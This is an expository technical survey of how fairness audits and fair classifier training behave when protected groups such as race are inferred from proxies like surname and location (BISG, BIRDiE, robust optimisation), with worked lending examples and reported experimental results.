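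Another test used 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The Black approval rate was 86.9% of the white rate. Weighting with standard BISG probabilities misestimated this ratio by 10.6 percentage points in a typical run, and the best regression misestimated it by 2.2 points.

The test favored the method in two ways. The public records contain no surnames, so the researchers drew artificial ones at random from names typical of each applicant's recorded race. The surname assumption therefore held by construction, although the locations were real. The best regression also used race probabilities adjusted for applicants' incomes, whereas the standard probabilities put the Hispanic share of applicants at 45% when it was actually 17%. Regression still beat weighting and labels when all of them used BISG, but part of the full improvement came from the better probabilities.

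In this test, assigning people their most likely race understated the gap between Black and white applicants. Chen and colleagues found that it overstated the gap in their national data, so an auditor cannot assume that the error is always in the same direction.

### Failures in lending, insurance and voter data

Greenwald and colleagues (2024) examined applications for small-business loans from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace. Fisher and colleagues report that weighting by BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when the race probabilities came from images of the applicants. The image-based probabilities are also predictions, so they may be wrong too. But the covariance formula predicts a smaller gap under BISG if lenders approve white applicants more often than minority applicants with the same surname and location.

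Many audits use regression to compare groups after allowing for factors such as credit scores. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that if the auditor treats BISG labels as true races in the regression, each coefficient becomes a mixture of the true group effects. Suppose Black drivers pay $1,200 for car insurance on average and white drivers pay $1,000. If 20% of the people labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the averages by label are $1,160 and $1,010, so the measured gap is $150 instead of $200.

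Xin and colleagues also linked North Carolina voters' stated race to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. The labelling errors varied with each ZIP code's racial mix and economic conditions. They remained correlated with the unexplained part of the premium after the researchers added control variables, so a regression could overstate or understate a gap. Because everyone in a ZIP code has the same premium in these data, conditional independence holds if ZIP code is among the proxies. Weighting with accurate probabilities would then give the correct average premium for each race, but replacing the probabilities with labels can still introduce an error.

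Marriage creates a different problem, because most married women in the United States take their husband's surname. An Asian woman who marries a white man may then have a surname that suggests she is white. Dasanaike (2026) found in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* that these women differ from other Asian women in party registration. Among voters registered with one of the two main parties, in states that record party registration, 35.4% of Asian women with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. Surname therefore predicts party among Asian women, which violates BIRDiE's assumption.

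Dasanaike used voter files covering more than 38 million voters in six states that record race. A version of BISG that includes first names correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. BIRDiE estimated a gender gap in party registration of 9.4 points among Asian voters, but the true gap was 5.2 points. The bias was small for most other voters.

A formula shows what determines the size of the problem for a weighted estimate. Let m be the share of a group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. Let p be the average probability of their true race that the model gives these women, and q the probability it gives the group's other women. If δ is the other women's average outcome minus theirs, then

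error = m(1 − m)(q − p) / [mp + (1 − m)q] × δ

With m = 10%, p = 0.1, q = 0.6 and δ = 15 points, the error is about 1.2 points. This figure includes only mistakes about the group's own women, not those about women of other races whom the model assigns to the group. Dasanaike's predictions from census data were largest in states such as Montana and Wyoming, where Asian populations are small and a large share of Asian women marry outside the group.

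Replacing married surnames with maiden names, where the middle name revealed them, reduced BIRDiE's error in estimating the gender gap in turnout among Asian voters from 4.2 to 2.8 points. Also ignoring surnames for women who share one with their partner and have no recorded maiden name reduced the error to 1.2 points. But this second change made the estimate for Black voters less accurate, because it discarded useful information about race. In Lebanon, women keep their surnames but move to their husband's electoral register, so location is the misleading proxy there.

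### What newer name models improve

Several recent models predict race better than BISG. Some of the improvement is for the roughly 10% of Americans whose surnames are too rare for the census file. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters. Their model converts names into lists of numbers, giving similar names similar numbers, so it can estimate the racial mix of a rare surname from names that resemble it. The version that uses full names improved predictions most and also reduced BISG's tendency to overestimate the white share of wealthy neighbourhoods.

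Chasalow and colleagues made a model for places and groups that have no table of names by race. It needs only short lists of names typical of each group, which an expert or a language model can supply, and it also uses the groups' geographic distribution if available. When they combined it with BIRDiE, the disparity estimates were nearly identical to those from BISG. Its main advantage is therefore that it works in more countries and for more groups.

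*STRATA* (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025) describes a company's neural network that reads names letter by letter and combines them with neighbourhood data. On a test set of 981,288 voters, BISG labelled 28.0% of non-white people as white, compared with 17.8% for the network. An earlier version of the paper gave BISG's error as 41.8%, a figure from a different experiment that the researchers have since retracted.

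Better predictions reduce the problem of rare names and give BIRDiE more accurate inputs. They do not remove the bias in a weighted estimate, because that bias depends on the covariance between group and decision that remains after conditioning on the proxies. A better proxy can even increase the error. In the city with no disparity, an auditor without any proxy would give everyone a 50% probability of belonging to group a and correctly estimate a DD of zero. Using area as a proxy raises the share of correct guesses from 50% to 80%, but the weighted estimate of DD becomes 18 points. The error is guaranteed to disappear only as the probabilities approach 0% or 100%.

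Improving accuracy also has a limited effect in real data. In the North Carolina test, using census blocks instead of counties raised BISG's accuracy from 76.2% to 79.6%, but all the disparity estimates improved only slightly. Switching from weighting to BIRDiE while keeping the same race probabilities made a far larger difference. Chalavadi and colleagues accept that higher accuracy alone cannot correct disparity estimates.

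### The assumptions compared

Except for the threshold method, every estimate here needs accurate group probabilities, so the table also covers the assumptions that supply them.

| Assumption | What it identifies | Can an auditor test it? | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence: decisions are unrelated to group among people with the same proxy values | Each group's approval rate, by weighting | No, because it is consistent with any pair of datasets that share the same proxies | White applicants have better credit histories than Black neighbours with the same surname |
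| Threshold method: people with a group's label have the same approval rate as its true members | Each group's approval rate, from labels | Only with records of people's true group | A lender favours rich neighbourhoods in a segregated city |
| BIRDiE: decisions are unrelated to surname among people of the same race, residence and other recorded characteristics | Each group's approval rate in each place, and from these the overall rates | In part: different surnames can give contradictory equations, but agreement proves nothing | Asian women who take a white husband's surname differ from other Asian women |
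| Regression on race probabilities: decisions are unrelated to all proxies among people of the same race | Each group's approval rate, assumed to be the same everywhere | In part, for the same reason as BIRDiE | Approval depends on the neighbourhood as well as on race |
| BISG: surname and residence are unrelated among people of the same race | The probability of each race for a given surname and place | Only with records of race, surname and residence together, such as some voter files | Indian and Chinese families, all counted as Asian, live in different places |
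| Matching populations: each proxy value has the same group mix among applicants as in the census | The group probabilities of a lender's own applicants | In part, if the auditor knows how many applicants belong to each group | Black residents of a postcode apply less often than their white neighbours |

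## How can a classifier be trained to be fair under every possible group assignment?

An auditor can report a range of possible disparities, but a developer has to choose one classifier. One option is to accept only classifiers whose disparity would be tolerable under every group assignment that fits the two datasets. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) turns the bounds of Kallus and colleagues into a training method based on this idea. The method needs only accurate group shares P(A | Z), not conditional independence or any assumption about surnames. Requiring fairness under every assignment lowers accuracy, and with a weak proxy, the classifiers that pass may be little better than giving everyone the same decision.

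### Training with known groups and with inferred ones

Wang and colleagues write G for a person's true group and Ĝ for a noisy group label, which correspond to A and Z here. The label can be an estimate of something other than the group. In one of their examples, the group is the language a person speaks at home, and the label is a noisy estimate of their country of residence.

A developer who knew A would solve

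minimise error(θ), subject to V(α; θ) ≤ 0 for every group α

where V(α; θ) is the violation for group α. For true positive rates,

V(α; θ) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = α, Y = 1) − ε

so no group's true positive rate may fall more than ε below the overall rate. A negative V means that the group meets the constraint with room to spare. The version for approval rates leaves out the condition Y = 1. With two groups of equal size, a limit of 5 points below the overall approval rate is the same as a limit of 10 points on demographic disparity (DD).

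The naive approach is to infer a group for everyone and train as if the labels were correct. This equalises the labelled groups, but the developer cares about the true groups. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting violation using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any single event. Suppose this distance is at most γ between the people labelled α and the true members of α. Approval is one such event, so the two approval rates also differ by at most γ. A classifier that meets the constraint for the labelled group can therefore violate it by at most γ for the true group.

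The distance depends on the features of the true group's members, which the developer cannot see. But if the labelled group and the true group are the same size, the distance is at most the share of the true group's members who have the wrong label. This is because the labelled group becomes the true group when that share of its members is replaced, and replacing them can't change any event's probability by more than that share.

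In the two-area city, labelling everyone in area 1 as group a and everyone in area 2 as group b mislabels 20% of each group. If the lender approves 55% of applicants in both areas, the labels show no disparity. Group a's true approval rate could be between 35% and 75%, and group b's rate is 110% minus that, so DD could be between −40 and +40 points. Here the naive bound is as wide as the range from the two datasets.

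The guarantee is weaker for true positive rates. Suppose 25 of every 100 people in a group would repay and 10 of the 100 have the wrong group label. If correcting the labels replaces 10 approved repayers with 10 refused ones, the group's true positive rate falls by 10/25, or 40 percentage points.

Experiments show that errors in group labels can undo ordinary fairness training. *FairSplit* (2026) describes a method that needs group labels during training and tests it on photographs of celebrities. Demographic disparity was about 53 points without fairness training and 18 points with correct labels. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels raised it to 28 points, and flipping 30% raised it to 53, about the same as without fairness training. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) found that fair ranking algorithms could produce unfair rankings when they used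 groups inferred by real systems. They advise developers not to use inferred groups for fair ranking unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

### Requiring fairness under the worst assignment

The alternative is to write the constraint in terms of the unknown weights and require it to hold for all their possible values. Let v be any quantity that depends only on a person's decision and outcome, such as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Its average within group α takes three steps to rewrite:

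1. By definition, the average is E[v × 1(A = α)] / P(A = α), where 1(A = α) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.
2. People with the same decision, outcome and proxy value all have the same v. Replacing each person's 0 or 1 with the average for such people therefore changes nothing. That average is w(α | ŷ, y, z), group α's share of the people with decision ŷ, outcome y and proxy value z.
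3. The group average is then E[v × w(α | Ŷ, Y, Z)] / P(A = α).

Unlike BISG probabilities, these soft group assignments can differ between an approved applicant and a refused neighbour with the same surname.

For a given classifier, the weights must meet the same three conditions as in an audit. One of them, the law-of-total-probability constraint, depends on the classifier:

sum over ŷ and y of w(α | ŷ, y, z) × P(Ŷ(θ) = ŷ, Y = y | Z = z) = P(A = α | Z = z)

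Call the set of all such weights W(θ). The robust training problem is

minimise error(θ), subject to [ max over w in W(θ) of V(α; θ, w) ] ≤ 0 for every group α

If the group shares are correct, W(θ) contains the true weights, so a classifier that meets the constraint for the worst weights in W(θ) also meets it for the true ones. Finding such a classifier is difficult, but this guarantee holds however the developer finds it.

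### Why the allowed assignments change during training

An auditor searches over w with the decisions fixed, but during training each change in θ changes the decisions and therefore the set W(θ). If the classifier approves 70 of the 100 applicants in area 1, the weight w(a | 1, area 1) could be as high as 1. If a new version approves 90, at least 10 of those approved must belong to group b, so the weight cannot exceed 0.89 and the old classifier's worst case is no longer possible.

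This dependence makes the problem non-convex, so a search can stop at a solution that is only locally best. If W were fixed and each V(α; θ, w) were a convex function of θ, the worst case would be convex too, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. That argument fails when W changes with θ. In the two-area city, approving nobody and approving everybody both give a DD of zero under every assignment, but a lender halfway between them, which approves 50% in each area, could have a disparity of 40 points.

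### The ideal algorithm

Wang and colleagues first describe an algorithm with a proof that it works. It treats training as a game between two players, one choosing the classifier and the other choosing penalties λ(α), one for each group. Both act on the same score, called a Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = error(θ) + sum over groups α of λ(α) × [ max over w in W(θ) of V(α; θ, w) ]

The first player wants a low score and the second a high one. Each round has three steps:

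1. Holding the penalties fixed, the first player finds the best possible response, which is a collection of classifiers with nearly the lowest achievable score.
2. The algorithm calculates each group's worst-case violation, averaged over that collection.
3. The second player raises the penalty for each group whose constraint fails and lowers it, though never below zero, for each group whose constraint holds.

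After T rounds, the output is the average of all the collections.

Step 1 is the hard part because W(θ) changes whenever the first player changes θ. The solution is to turn the law-of-total-probability constraint into additional penalties. The weights w then only have to be non-negative and sum to 1, and these conditions do not depend on θ. This creates a second game inside the first. An oracle, a routine assumed to find the overall minimum, chooses θ and the new penalties together, while w moves in small steps towards a worse case.

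The proof extends work on constrained training in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018), which points out that optimising a Lagrangian directly is not guaranteed to succeed on non-convex problems. With a good enough oracle, the average error over T rounds exceeds that of the best robustly fair classifier by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). The average worst-case violation shrinks at the same rate. This is slow, since halving either bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

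The method is hard to use in practice because many classifiers, including neural networks, have no efficient oracle. It also outputs a random mixture of classifiers, so a lender would have to draw one at random for each applicant, and two people with identical applications could get different decisions.

### The practical algorithm

The version that Wang and colleagues actually ran replaces the oracle with simple updates. In each round it does the following:

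1. Hold the classifier fixed and find the weights w in W(θ) that make the penalised violations largest, by linear programming or a gradient method.
2. Hold w fixed and move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Update the penalties as before.

At the end of training, the developer keeps the classifier with the lowest training loss among those that met all the robust constraints. The result is one classifier instead of a random mixture, but the procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

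Step 2 can appear to reduce DD without reducing the worst-case DD, because it holds w fixed. Suppose the lender approves 55% in both areas. In the worst case for group b, all 55 approved applicants in area 1 and 20 of the 55 in area 2 belong to group a, which gives a DD of 40 points. If the lender cuts approvals to 50% in both areas while w stays fixed, group a has 50 approvals in area 1 and about 18 in area 2, and DD appears to fall to 36 points. But all 20 members of group a in area 2 could still be among the approved, so solving for w again returns DD to 40 points. Repeated steps would keep lowering the approval rate without reducing the worst-case DD until the rate dropped below 20%.

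Gradient steps also need a constraint that changes smoothly with θ, but a tiny change in θ usually leaves every decision, and therefore the approval rates, unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the hinge function, a sloping upper bound on the 0-or-1 decision, and allowed some extra slack because the hinge overstates violations.

In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020) propose a rival method for labels with known error rates. They also object that the ideal algorithm's guarantees hold only on average over a random mixture, and that the practical algorithm does not inherit them. The criticism is fair, but a developer can check the finished classifier. Once θ is fixed, finding the worst-case disparity is the audit problem that Kallus and colleagues solved, so if training has failed, the range of possible disparities will be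 too wide. The developer cannot find out, however, whether a more accurate classifier would also have passed.

### A version that needs only an error rate

Sometimes the developer knows roughly how often the labels are wrong but not how the errors are distributed between groups. For this case, Wang and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The developer sets a limit γ on the share of each group's members who have the wrong label, and the fairness constraint must hold for every distribution of features and outcomes within a total variation distance γ of the labelled group's. During training, an adversary shifts up to γ of the group's total weight from some people in the dataset to others to make the violation as large as possible.

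DRO is simpler to analyse than soft assignments, but it guards against cases that cannot occur. Suppose the lender in the two-area city approves 5% of applicants in both areas, or ten people. The labels are wrong for 20% of each group, so DRO allows for an approval rate in group a of up to 5% + 20% = 25%, which would mean 25 loans to group a when the lender made only ten. With soft assignments, the law-of-total-probability constraint rules this out, and group a's highest possible rate is 10%.

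### What robustness costs in the two-area city

Even with soft assignments, the constraint can be very hard to satisfy. If the lender approves the same share of applicants in both areas, the possible disparities are as follows.

| Approval rate in both areas | Range of possible DD |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | −10 to +10 points |
| 10% | −20 to +20 points |
| 20% to 80% | −40 to +40 points |
| 95% | −10 to +10 points |
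| 100% | 0 |

At a 55% approval rate, the lender makes 110 loans, of which group a could have received anywhere from 35 to 75. At 5%, it makes ten loans, so even if all of them went to one group, the approval rates would be 10% and 0%. The range narrows because the lender makes fewer loans, and we know no more than before about who receives them.

To keep DD between −10 and +10 points under every assignment, the lender must make no more than ten loans or refuse no more than ten of the 200 applicants, even if it uses different approval rates in the two areas. Approving almost everyone in one area and almost no one in the other would also narrow the range of DD, but the disparity would be about 60 points.

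The loss of accuracy can be severe. In the earlier table of outcomes, 120 of the 200 applicants would repay, and a lender with perfect foresight could approve exactly those 120. Under the robust 10-point limit, the same lender does best by refusing ten defaulters and approving everyone else, including the other 70 defaulters. It is then wrong about 35% of applicants, compared with 40% for a lender that has no information and approves everyone.

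Some classifiers that fail are perfectly fair. A lottery that approves 55% of applicants at random treats all groups alike, yet its possible disparity is 40 points, because the method uses only the numbers of decisions and outcomes at each proxy value, not how the classifier made the decisions. A developer who knew how income and credit history varied by race within each area could rule out many assignments, but neither dataset contains that information.

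Some of the classifiers that pass may be very unfair by another standard. If the lender with a 5% approval rate gives all ten of its loans to group a, it meets a 10-point limit while approving nobody in group b. Celis and colleagues raise this objection to constraints on differences in general, and constrain the ratio of the groups' rates instead, as the US 80% guideline does. A developer who uses robust constraints on differences should therefore check the ratio as well, especially when approvals are rare.

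A better proxy makes the fairness limit less restrictive. If area 1 were 98% group a and area 2 were 2% group a, and a lender approved 55% of applicants in both areas, the disparity could be at most 4 points in either direction. The lender could meet the 10-point limit without making nearly the same decision for everyone.

### The Adult and Credit experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the naive approach, DRO and soft assignments by training linear classifiers on two public datasets. Adult has records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups were white, Black and other, and each group's true positive rate could be at most 5 points below the overall rate. Credit has records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, and the task is to predict who will default. The groups were three levels of education. Each group's true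 positive rate could be at most 3 points below the overall rate, and its false positive rate at most 3 points above.

Both datasets contain the true groups, so the researchers created noisy group labels. They randomly selected between 10% and 50% of people and moved each to one of the other two groups at random. The classifiers could use the noisy label as a feature. During training, the researchers used the true groups only to estimate how these groups relate to the noisy labels. They repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data and measured fairness violations for the true groups.

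Training with the true groups met the fairness limit with almost no increase in the error rate. On Adult, an unconstrained classifier had an error rate of 14.5% and exceeded the permitted gap by 2.3 points. Training with the true groups brought the gap to 4.7 points below the limit, with an error rate of 14.6%. On Credit, the gap fell from 2.6 points above the limit to 1.1 points below it, and the error rate stayed at 18.0%.

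The naive approach kept error rates close to these figures at every noise level. It also met the constraints for the noisy labels, but its violations for the true groups grew as the noise increased. The two robust methods had these results, with violations in percentage points:

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | DRO: error | DRO: violation | Soft assignments: error | Soft assignments: violation |
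|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 10% | 15.2% | +0.2 | 14.8% | −4.8 |
| Adult, 20% | 20.0% | −4.5 | 15.7% | −4.8 |
| Adult, 30% | 21.6% | −4.4 | 15.8% | +0.2 |
| Adult, 40% | 20.9% | −1.9 | 18.8% | −1.6 |
| Adult, 50% | 21.9% | −3.0 | 21.8% | +0.4 |
| Credit, 10% | 20.6% | −0.6 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| Credit, 20% | 20.9% | −0.8 | 18.2% | +0.4 |
| Credit, 30% | 21.2% | −0.6 | 19.8% | −2.5 |
| Credit, 40% | 21.0% | −1.7 | 21.3% | −2.8 |
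| Credit, 50% | 21.1% | −1.5 | 21.1% | −1.4 |

Both methods essentially met the constraints. The few positive average violations were all within one standard error of zero. Soft assignments were clearly more accurate than DRO when up to 30% of the labels were wrong, but the advantage had disappeared by 50%.

A classifier that always predicts "no" is wrong 24% of the time on Adult, where 24% of people have high incomes, and about 22% of the time on Credit. At 50% noise, both robust methods had lost roughly three quarters of the unconstrained classifier's advantage over this baseline, while removing fairness violations of only 2 to 3 points. On Adult, the original violation had a standard error of 1.6 points, so there was not much unfairness to remove.

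The noise in these experiments was also simpler than the errors of real proxies. Mislabelled people were a random sample of their group, whereas a proxy based on postcode may mislabel Black families in mostly white areas, who may differ from other Black families in income and credit history. The results show that the methods can meet the constraints under random errors, and that the naive approach can fail even then. The experiments did not test the methods on the non-random errors that would justify using them.

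Moving people between groups at random also breaks the condition behind the DRO guarantee that each group's label must cover as many people as the group itself. If a group makes up 10% of the population, roughly the Black share of Adult, and 10% of everyone's labels are wrong, then 13.5% of people get that group's label, and a third of them don't belong to it. The labelled group can then differ from the true one by more than the 10% the researchers allowed for. DRO still met the constraints on average, even though the theorem doesn't cover this case.

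The experiments also did not test a mismatch between the main and auxiliary datasets, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. This is a serious gap for lenders that rely on a census. If the census shares are wrong for a lender's applicants, W(θ) may not contain the true weights, and a classifier can satisfy every robust constraint but still exceed the limit in reality.

### One constraint for each possible assignment

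The follow-up paper *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) imposes a separate constraint for every way of assigning individuals to groups that fits the known group shares. All of these constraints hold exactly when the worst one does. The number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of people, so nobody could store a penalty for each.

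They train a second model that takes an assignment as input and returns the penalty. In each round, the algorithm draws a random assignment and uses its constraints to adjust both the classifier and the penalty model. The method never has to find the worst-case assignment, and it works for other problems with huge numbers of constraints, such as fairness across every combination of race, sex and age.

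On Adult, with the same noise as before, the new method was more accurate than soft assignments when many labels were wrong. Its error rate was 15.7% at 40% noise and 18.9% at 50%, compared with 18.8% and 21.8% for soft assignments. At 20% noise, soft assignments had a lower error rate, 15.7% against 16.8%. The new method's average violation was negative at every noise level except 10%, where it was +1.5 points with a standard error of 3.5.

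The greater accuracy probably comes from enforcing a weaker requirement, because random draws almost never produce an extreme assignment. When the lender in the two-area city approves 55% in both areas, DD could be as large as 40 points, but about 95% of the assignments that match the group totals give a DD within 11 points of zero. With more applicants, the DD values from random assignments cluster even more tightly around zero. Training on these assignments is close to assuming conditional independence, the assumption robust training was meant to avoid.

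The penalty model can also be too simple to give different assignments different penalties. In the extreme case, every assignment gets the same penalty, and the classifier has to satisfy the constraints only on average. For every assignment in which that lender favours group a by 40 points, there is another in which it favours group b by 40 points, so the average is zero and the lender passes. Narasimhan and colleagues present this fallback as an advantage, because the method still does something sensible when it cannot satisfy every constraint. One reviewer objected, in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020), that the algorithm in effect solves a different problem from the one stated in the paper. For a developer who wants protection against the worst assignment, that objection is decisive unless a separate audit of the finished classifier shows an acceptable range.

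### Tests by other researchers

Later comparisons have been less favourable to soft assignments. Celis and colleagues ran the method on the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, after changing the label of 30% of women and 10% of men. They aimed to equalise the two groups' false positive rates, so a ratio of 1 would be perfect.

| Method | Accuracy | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
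| No constraint | 80% | 0.45 |
| Soft assignments | 70% | 0.76 |
| Celis and colleagues' method, strict setting | 77% | 0.91 |

Soft assignments were less accurate than always predicting "no", which would be right 76% of the time. With race as the protected attribute, the two methods were much closer. Soft assignments had 76% accuracy and a ratio of 0.92, while the method of Celis and colleagues had 77% and 0.88. Celis and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and their method had an easier task because it assumes that labels flip at known rates rather than guarding against every possible pattern of errors.

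In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 classifiers, none of them their own, on four datasets, flipping between 10% and 90% of the labels for sex. Soft assignments were inaccurate on all four datasets, and their fairness varied with the noise. DRO's fairness varied less with the noise, but it too was often inaccurate. Two fairness methods that make no allowance for noise did well throughout. One of them reweights the training data to balance groups and outcomes.

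That last result is weaker support for the naive approach than it seems. When half the labels are flipped, they contain no information about sex, so they cannot explain why the classifier is still fair. The measure of unfairness was also lenient. It averages the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, so a 10-point gap in one direction cancels a 10-point gap in the other.

Soft assignments had poor accuracy in this study even without any noise, so robustness alone cannot explain it. When every label is correct, only one group assignment fits the data, and the robust constraint is the same as the ordinary one. The problem must then be in the training procedure or its settings. Ghosh and colleagues found that the classifiers trained with soft assignments and DRO gave more weight to the sex label than to any other feature, which may be one cause.

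## What can be gained from a few true labels or a predictor with known error?

Robust training is restrictive because it guards against every group assignment that fits the two datasets, however unlikely. A developer with slightly more information can rule out many of these assignments. Some lenders know the race of a few applicants, for example from a voluntary survey. Others have a model that predicts people's group and know how often it is wrong. The methods below use such information, and all of them must account for errors in the predicted groups.

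### Fair for inferred groups, unfair for true ones

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which making predictions fair for inferred groups leaves them unfair for the true groups. Suppose a model gives credit scores between 0 and 1 to 100 applicants in each of two groups.

| Original score | Members of group a | Members of group b | Likelier group |
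|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80 | 0 | a |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | 60 | b |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20 | 40 | b |

Assigning each person to their more likely group is correct for 180 of the 200 people. To equalise scores across the inferred groups, the developer adds 0.3 to every score up to 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from every higher score. Scores in both inferred groups are then spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8.

If the lender approves everyone with a new score above 0.55, it approves 40 of the 80 people inferred to be in group a and 60 of the 120 inferred to be in group b, which is half of each. But 20 of those 60 really belong to group a, so the true approval rates are 60% for group a and 40% for group b, a disparity of 20 percentage points. The inferred groups are correct for 90% of people, but all the errors are among people with scores above 0.55.

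A second example starts with a rule that is fair when it uses people's true groups. Original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group a and from 0.5 to 1 in group b. The rule adjusts the scores so that half of each group ends up above 0.625. If the developer applies the rule to inferred groups instead, it treats everyone with an original score above 0.5 as a member of group b, including half of group a. Only 25% of group a then ends up above 0.625, compared with 50% of group b.

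### Bracketing the disparity with two estimates

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, by Elzayn, Black and colleagues, combines true labels for a small part of the main dataset with group probabilities, such as those from BISG, for everyone. Write p for a person's probability of belonging to group a. The method compares two estimates of demographic disparity (DD): the weighted estimate, which was 18 points in the two-area city, and the regression estimate, which was 50. With two groups, the regression estimate is the slope of the straight line that best predicts approval from p. The errors of the two estimates depend on two covariances:

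weighted estimate = DD − C₁ / Var(A)
regression estimate = DD + C₂ / Var(p)

Here A is 1 for group a and 0 for group b, and Var is the variance. C₁ is the average covariance that biases the weighted estimate, and it is positive if group a tends to be approved more often than group b among people with the same p. C₂ is the average covariance between approval and p among people in the same group. It is positive if, for example, members of group a are approved more often in areas where their group is more common.

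If the two covariances have the same sign, the true disparity lies between the weighted estimate and the regression estimate. The weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate too high when both covariances are positive, and the reverse is true when both are negative. If the signs differ, the two estimates are either both too high or both too low.

| | City with a disparity | City with no disparity |
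|---|---|---|
| C₁ | +0.030 | −0.045 |
| C₂ | +0.018 | +0.045 |
| Weighted estimate | 18 points | 18 points |
| Regression estimate | 50 points | 50 points |
| True DD | 30 points | 0 points |

An auditor without labels cannot tell these two cities apart. With a labelled sample, the auditor can estimate C₁ by sorting people into bins with similar p and comparing the groups within each bin. The auditor can estimate C₂ by checking whether approval rises with p within each group. The labels are essential because the two estimates that form the bracket always have the same sign, so the bracket excludes zero even when the true disparity is zero.

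The same formulas work for true positive rate disparity (TPRD) if the auditor includes only people whose true outcome is positive. The probability p must then be the share of group a among people with that proxy value and a positive outcome. A census does not provide this share.

Inaccurate group probabilities can also make the bracket exclude the true value. Suppose BISG gives applicants an average 30% probability of being Black, but only 20% of the labelled applicants are Black. Elzayn, Black and colleagues suggest using the labelled sample to fit a line that predicts true group from BISG probability, then using the line's predictions for everyone. This correction is an advantage over methods that have to rely on the census.

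### How much do the labels add?

The researchers tested the bracket on voter records from six southern US states where voters report their race. They trained models to predict who voted in 2016 and compared the predictions for Black and non-Black voters. They used 150,000 records from each state, 1,500 of which had a true race label. The bracket contained the true disparity in every case, allowing for sampling error. On average, it was 3.8 times narrower than the range from Kallus and colleagues' method, which consistently spanned −50 to +50 points. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among criminal defendants, the bracket was 1.7 times narrower on average, with half of 1,226 defendants labelled.

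The comparison is uneven because the method of Kallus and colleagues uses no labels. Once a random sample of the main dataset has true labels, the disparity is identified, and an auditor can estimate it by comparing the groups within that sample. In the city with a 30-point disparity, 1,500 random labels would give an estimate of 30 points, plus or minus about 5, which is much more informative than a bracket from 18 to 50.

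The voter data support the same conclusion. Narrowing a range of about 100 points by a factor of 3.8 leaves it about 26 points wide. If a quarter of 1,500 labelled voters are Black and about half of each group are predicted to vote, comparing the two groups directly gives a 95% confidence interval only about 12 points wide.

The bracket is more useful when the labelled people are not a random sample, such as people who answer a voluntary question about race. It needs only the signs of the two covariances, which are more likely than their exact sizes to be the same for respondents and everyone else. But the sign can be hard to establish if the groups differ only slightly. With 1,500 labels in the two-area city, group a's average lead within areas has a standard error of about 3 points, so the labels could establish the sign of a 19-point lead but not a 3-point one.

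### Turning the upper bound into a training constraint

A developer can use the same result to limit the disparity of a new classifier. Elzayn, Black and colleagues solve two problems and keep the more accurate solution:

1. Minimise the prediction error subject to: regression estimate ≤ ε, C₁ ≥ 0 and C₂ ≥ 0.
2. Minimise the prediction error subject to: regression estimate ≥ −ε, C₁ ≤ 0 and C₂ ≤ 0.

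The regression estimate is computed from the whole training set, and the covariances from the labelled people. In the first problem, C₂ ≥ 0 ensures that the true disparity is no higher than the regression estimate. C₁ ≥ 0 ensures that the true disparity is not far below zero, which would mean a large disparity in favour of group b.

An auditor can only check whether the covariances have the same sign, but a developer searching for a classifier can require that they do. The search then rejects some fair classifiers. For example, it would reject the classifier in the city with no disparity, because the regression estimate there is 50 points and the covariances have opposite signs.

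As with robust training, the theory covers only a random mixture of classifiers, but in their experiments the researchers kept the single best classifier that met the constraints on the training data.

They trained models on 150,000 Florida voter records, again with 1,500 labels. Without constraints, DD and TPRD were 28 to 29 points, and the false positive rate disparity was 21 points. They ran 12 experiments, with four limits for each of the three measures. Their method met the limit on new data in all 12. Training on the labelled people alone never met it, nor did a method that learned from everyone but enforced fairness only on the labelled people. Soft assignments, the robust method of Wang and colleagues, met the limit once, although the available code did not cover DD.

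For TPRD, the new method was generally more accurate than soft assignments, even though its disparity was much smaller. In other cases its accuracy was often only comparable. These results, published in 2024, are stronger evidence for the method than the measurement results because they also include a comparison with using the labels directly. However, the labels were a random sample, and labels from a lender's volunteers might give the wrong signs for the covariances.

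### A worst-case bound from a predictor's error rates

Sometimes no dataset contains both the protected attribute and the true outcome. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, consider one organisation that has data on features and group membership, and another that has data on features and outcomes. The first trains a model to predict group membership and tells the second how often the model errs in each direction. The second then works out how unfair its classifier could be.

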